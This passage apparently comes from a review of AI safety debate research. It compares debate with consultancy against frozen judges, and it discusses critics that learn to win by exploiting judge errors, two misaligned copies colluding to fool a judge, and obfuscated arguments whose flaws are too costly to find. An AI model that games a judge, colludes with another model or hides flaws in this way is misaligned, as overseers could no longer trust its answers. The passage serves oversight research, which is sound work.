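At the weakest setting, the players revealed cells at random and gave the answer the judge favored on average over all such choices. As the consultant searched harder against a frozen judge, accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the set of images. When debaters searched equally hard, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of where it started. At full strength, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy.

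Debate never beat the random starting point by more than 3 points. The opponent seemed mainly to keep the first player away from the rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge, and skipping the search would have done that almost as well. When the researchers trained the judge on the cells each method produced, its accuracy was about the same under debate and consultancy.

This favors light optimization where random evidence is informative, as with pictures of digits and clothes. Random lines from a long book would seldom answer a question about it, so a policy has to search for evidence, and an opponent that limits the damage is more useful. The judges were also tiny networks. Some saw the first player's proposed answer as well as the pixels, but none received an explanation in words.

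### Which part of the argument debate answers

Debate is a good answer to the claim that a policy trained against a frozen judge will keep finding wrong outputs that the judge accepts. The critic keeps training while the judge stays frozen, so the policy faces an opponent that keeps changing. In the DeepMind runs, this was enough to keep accuracy at its peak for the rest of training. Debate also removes the need for a person to label every new exploit, which was the main drawback of retraining a judge.

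Debate does not remove the judge's errors, so critiques can exploit them too. The judge accepts some false critiques, and training finds them among the vast number of possible ones. In both of the best-documented training experiments, the critic learned to win by exploiting the judge. In one of them, a word limit controlled this by making a particular weakness harder to exploit, but a more capable critic might fit an equally misleading argument into 100 words.

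The move still helps, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it, while one that rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. Nobody deploys the critic, either. Wells and colleagues' generator kept improving for these reasons. The protection lasts only while right answers win more often than even the kind of wrong answer that best survives the critic. If the critic can persuade the judge to reject every right answer but fails against one type of mistake, training will favor that mistake.

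Developers should measure the acceptance rates of right and wrong answers separately during training, on problems with known solutions. An increase in rejections of right answers would reveal a dominant critic early, while the two rates still differ and the policy can learn from the difference.

An honest critic also needs a judge it can persuade. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic with the correct answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. Another critic, rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, improved only slowly. The model could often tell whether a solution was right but struggled to convince the judge. Debate also requires the players to compete. Two copies of a misaligned model could instead collude to fool the judge, so the team proposes starting debate training before a model is likely to do this.

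### Obfuscated arguments

A critic would lose to some false arguments even if the judge never made a mistake. An *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that takes too much work to find. Suppose a proof has 1,000 plausible-looking steps, one of which is false. The critic may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step fails. If it has to guess, it will point to a sound step 999 times in 1,000, and a perfect judge will find nothing wrong with that step.

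This difficulty is separate from judge hacking, because it comes from the effort needed to find the flaw, not from any error in the verdict. Short competition problems barely test for it. Arnesen and colleagues warned that stronger debaters might learn to draw out debates in this way. The plan behind Radhakrishnan's experiments allowed a debate to end undecided, so that a judge would not have to rule on an argument neither side could resolve.

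Theorists have proposed a variant called prover–estimator debate to reduce the problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of it, using reinforcement learning to train language models on long-context reasoning tasks. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.
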